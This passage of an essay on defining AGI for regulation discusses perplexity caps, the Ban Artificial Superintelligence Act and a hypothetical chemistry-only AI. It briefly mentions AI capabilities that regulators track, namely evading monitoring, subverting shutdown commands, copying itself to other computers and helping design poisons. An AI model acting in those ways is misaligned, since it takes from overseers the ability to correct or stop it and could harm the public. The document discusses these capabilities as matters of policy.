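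Comparing companies would be difficult even if all acted in good faith, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule forbidding average losses below 0.70 would then allow the first model and forbid the second. Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage, because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

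Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially because a cap would push companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

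Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measures HLCAI in one field. Lorica also wants to track how much of the work on new models is done by AI. In practice, then, the alternative to a single general limit is a mix of general and field-specific limits.

Perplexity, like g, represents general ability as a single quantity. That seems reasonable for comparing models trained in similar ways, but it is little help in predicting what a model will be able to do. As Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

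### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban some AI systems. Sanders' office announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The full text was not yet available, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month, and it has not become law.

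*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. Penalties go up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

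The first definition describes AGI. Superintelligence usually means performance better than every human's, as in the top row of the grid by Morris and colleagues, but a system only has to match human performance to meet the bill's definition. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary office worker might therefore be illegal. Some existing models might be too, as suggested by the title of a November 2026 *Reason* article, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..."

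*Reason* also reports that the bill would outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Such a list can cover a system before it becomes general, so it works more like Anthropic's thresholds than like the bill's main definition. The sponsors' summary separately mentions two dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would make developers remove: subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A system could have either capability without being an AGI.

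Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and described it as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would prohibit one kind of HLCAI because of what it might lead to. It makes most sense if automated AI research is a likely route to superintelligence, though it need not be the only one.

### A brilliant chemist that can do nothing else

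Suppose a company builds a system that is better than any human at chemistry. It can predict how compounds will react, plan the synthesis of a new drug and work out how poisonous a molecule is, but it can't write a program, summarise a lease or plan a journey. This system is clearly an HLCAI but not an AGI.

| Definition or rule | Does it cover the system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No | Both cover all work |
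| HLMI in the 2019 survey | Not alone | It could be one of many machines that qualify together |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Most valuable work is not chemistry |
| The reported $100 billion test | Possibly | New drugs and materials might earn that much |
| Microsoft's terms since April 2026 | Irrelevant | Payments do not depend on technical progress |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds | Very probably | It could help to design new poisons |
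| Anthropic's AI-research threshold | No | It can't do AI research |
| A limit on perplexity | No | It predicts ordinary text badly, if at all |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably not | Its abilities lie in one field |

The last answer is less certain than it looks, because the bill's summary refers to a broad range of "domains or tasks" and a working chemist does hundreds of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that a machine able to do all of them has the necessary breadth. The company's lawyers would answer that the tasks all belong to one field, and a court would have to decide how finely to divide chemistry. The list of precursor traits could also cover the system if any trait concerned dangerous knowledge.

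A government that relied only on a perplexity limit could leave the AI system most capable of designing poisons unregulated. But the weapons thresholds would not apply to a general assistant with little knowledge of chemistry, even if it could run a company, persuade voters and copy itself to other computers.

### Whether to drop AGI as a milestone

Some researchers think the field should stop using AGI as a goal. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the word makes people appear to agree on an aim when they don't, and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. The paper recommends more specific goals. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with the speed at which a system learns new skills.

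The history of the Microsoft agreement supports the critics. The two companies tried a profit target, then a panel of experts, and finally agreed on payments that don't depend on technical progress. The surveys also support the critics, since experts gave dates 70 years apart for two milestones that ought to be nearly the same. Anyone who writes a contract or a criminal law needs a test that both sides can apply, and the word AGI doesn't provide one.

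Planning is different because some plans depend on how many kinds of work AI can do. If AI learns to translate, an employment ministry can retrain translators as bookkeepers or teaching assistants. That policy fails if machines become competent at nearly all office work within a few years, since there would be nothing to retrain people for. The ministry could not tell from separate milestones for translation, bookkeeping and teaching that AI might reach them all together, so it needs a term for that possibility, even a rough one.

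The ministry could talk about AGI in its long-term plans but use something measurable to decide when to act. Governments similarly plan for an ageing population without agreeing on when old age begins, but set an exact age in pension laws. The wording of the 2019 survey would be a reasonable start, because it refers to a published list of tasks. The ministry could lower the survey's 90% to whatever share would overwhelm its retraining schemes.
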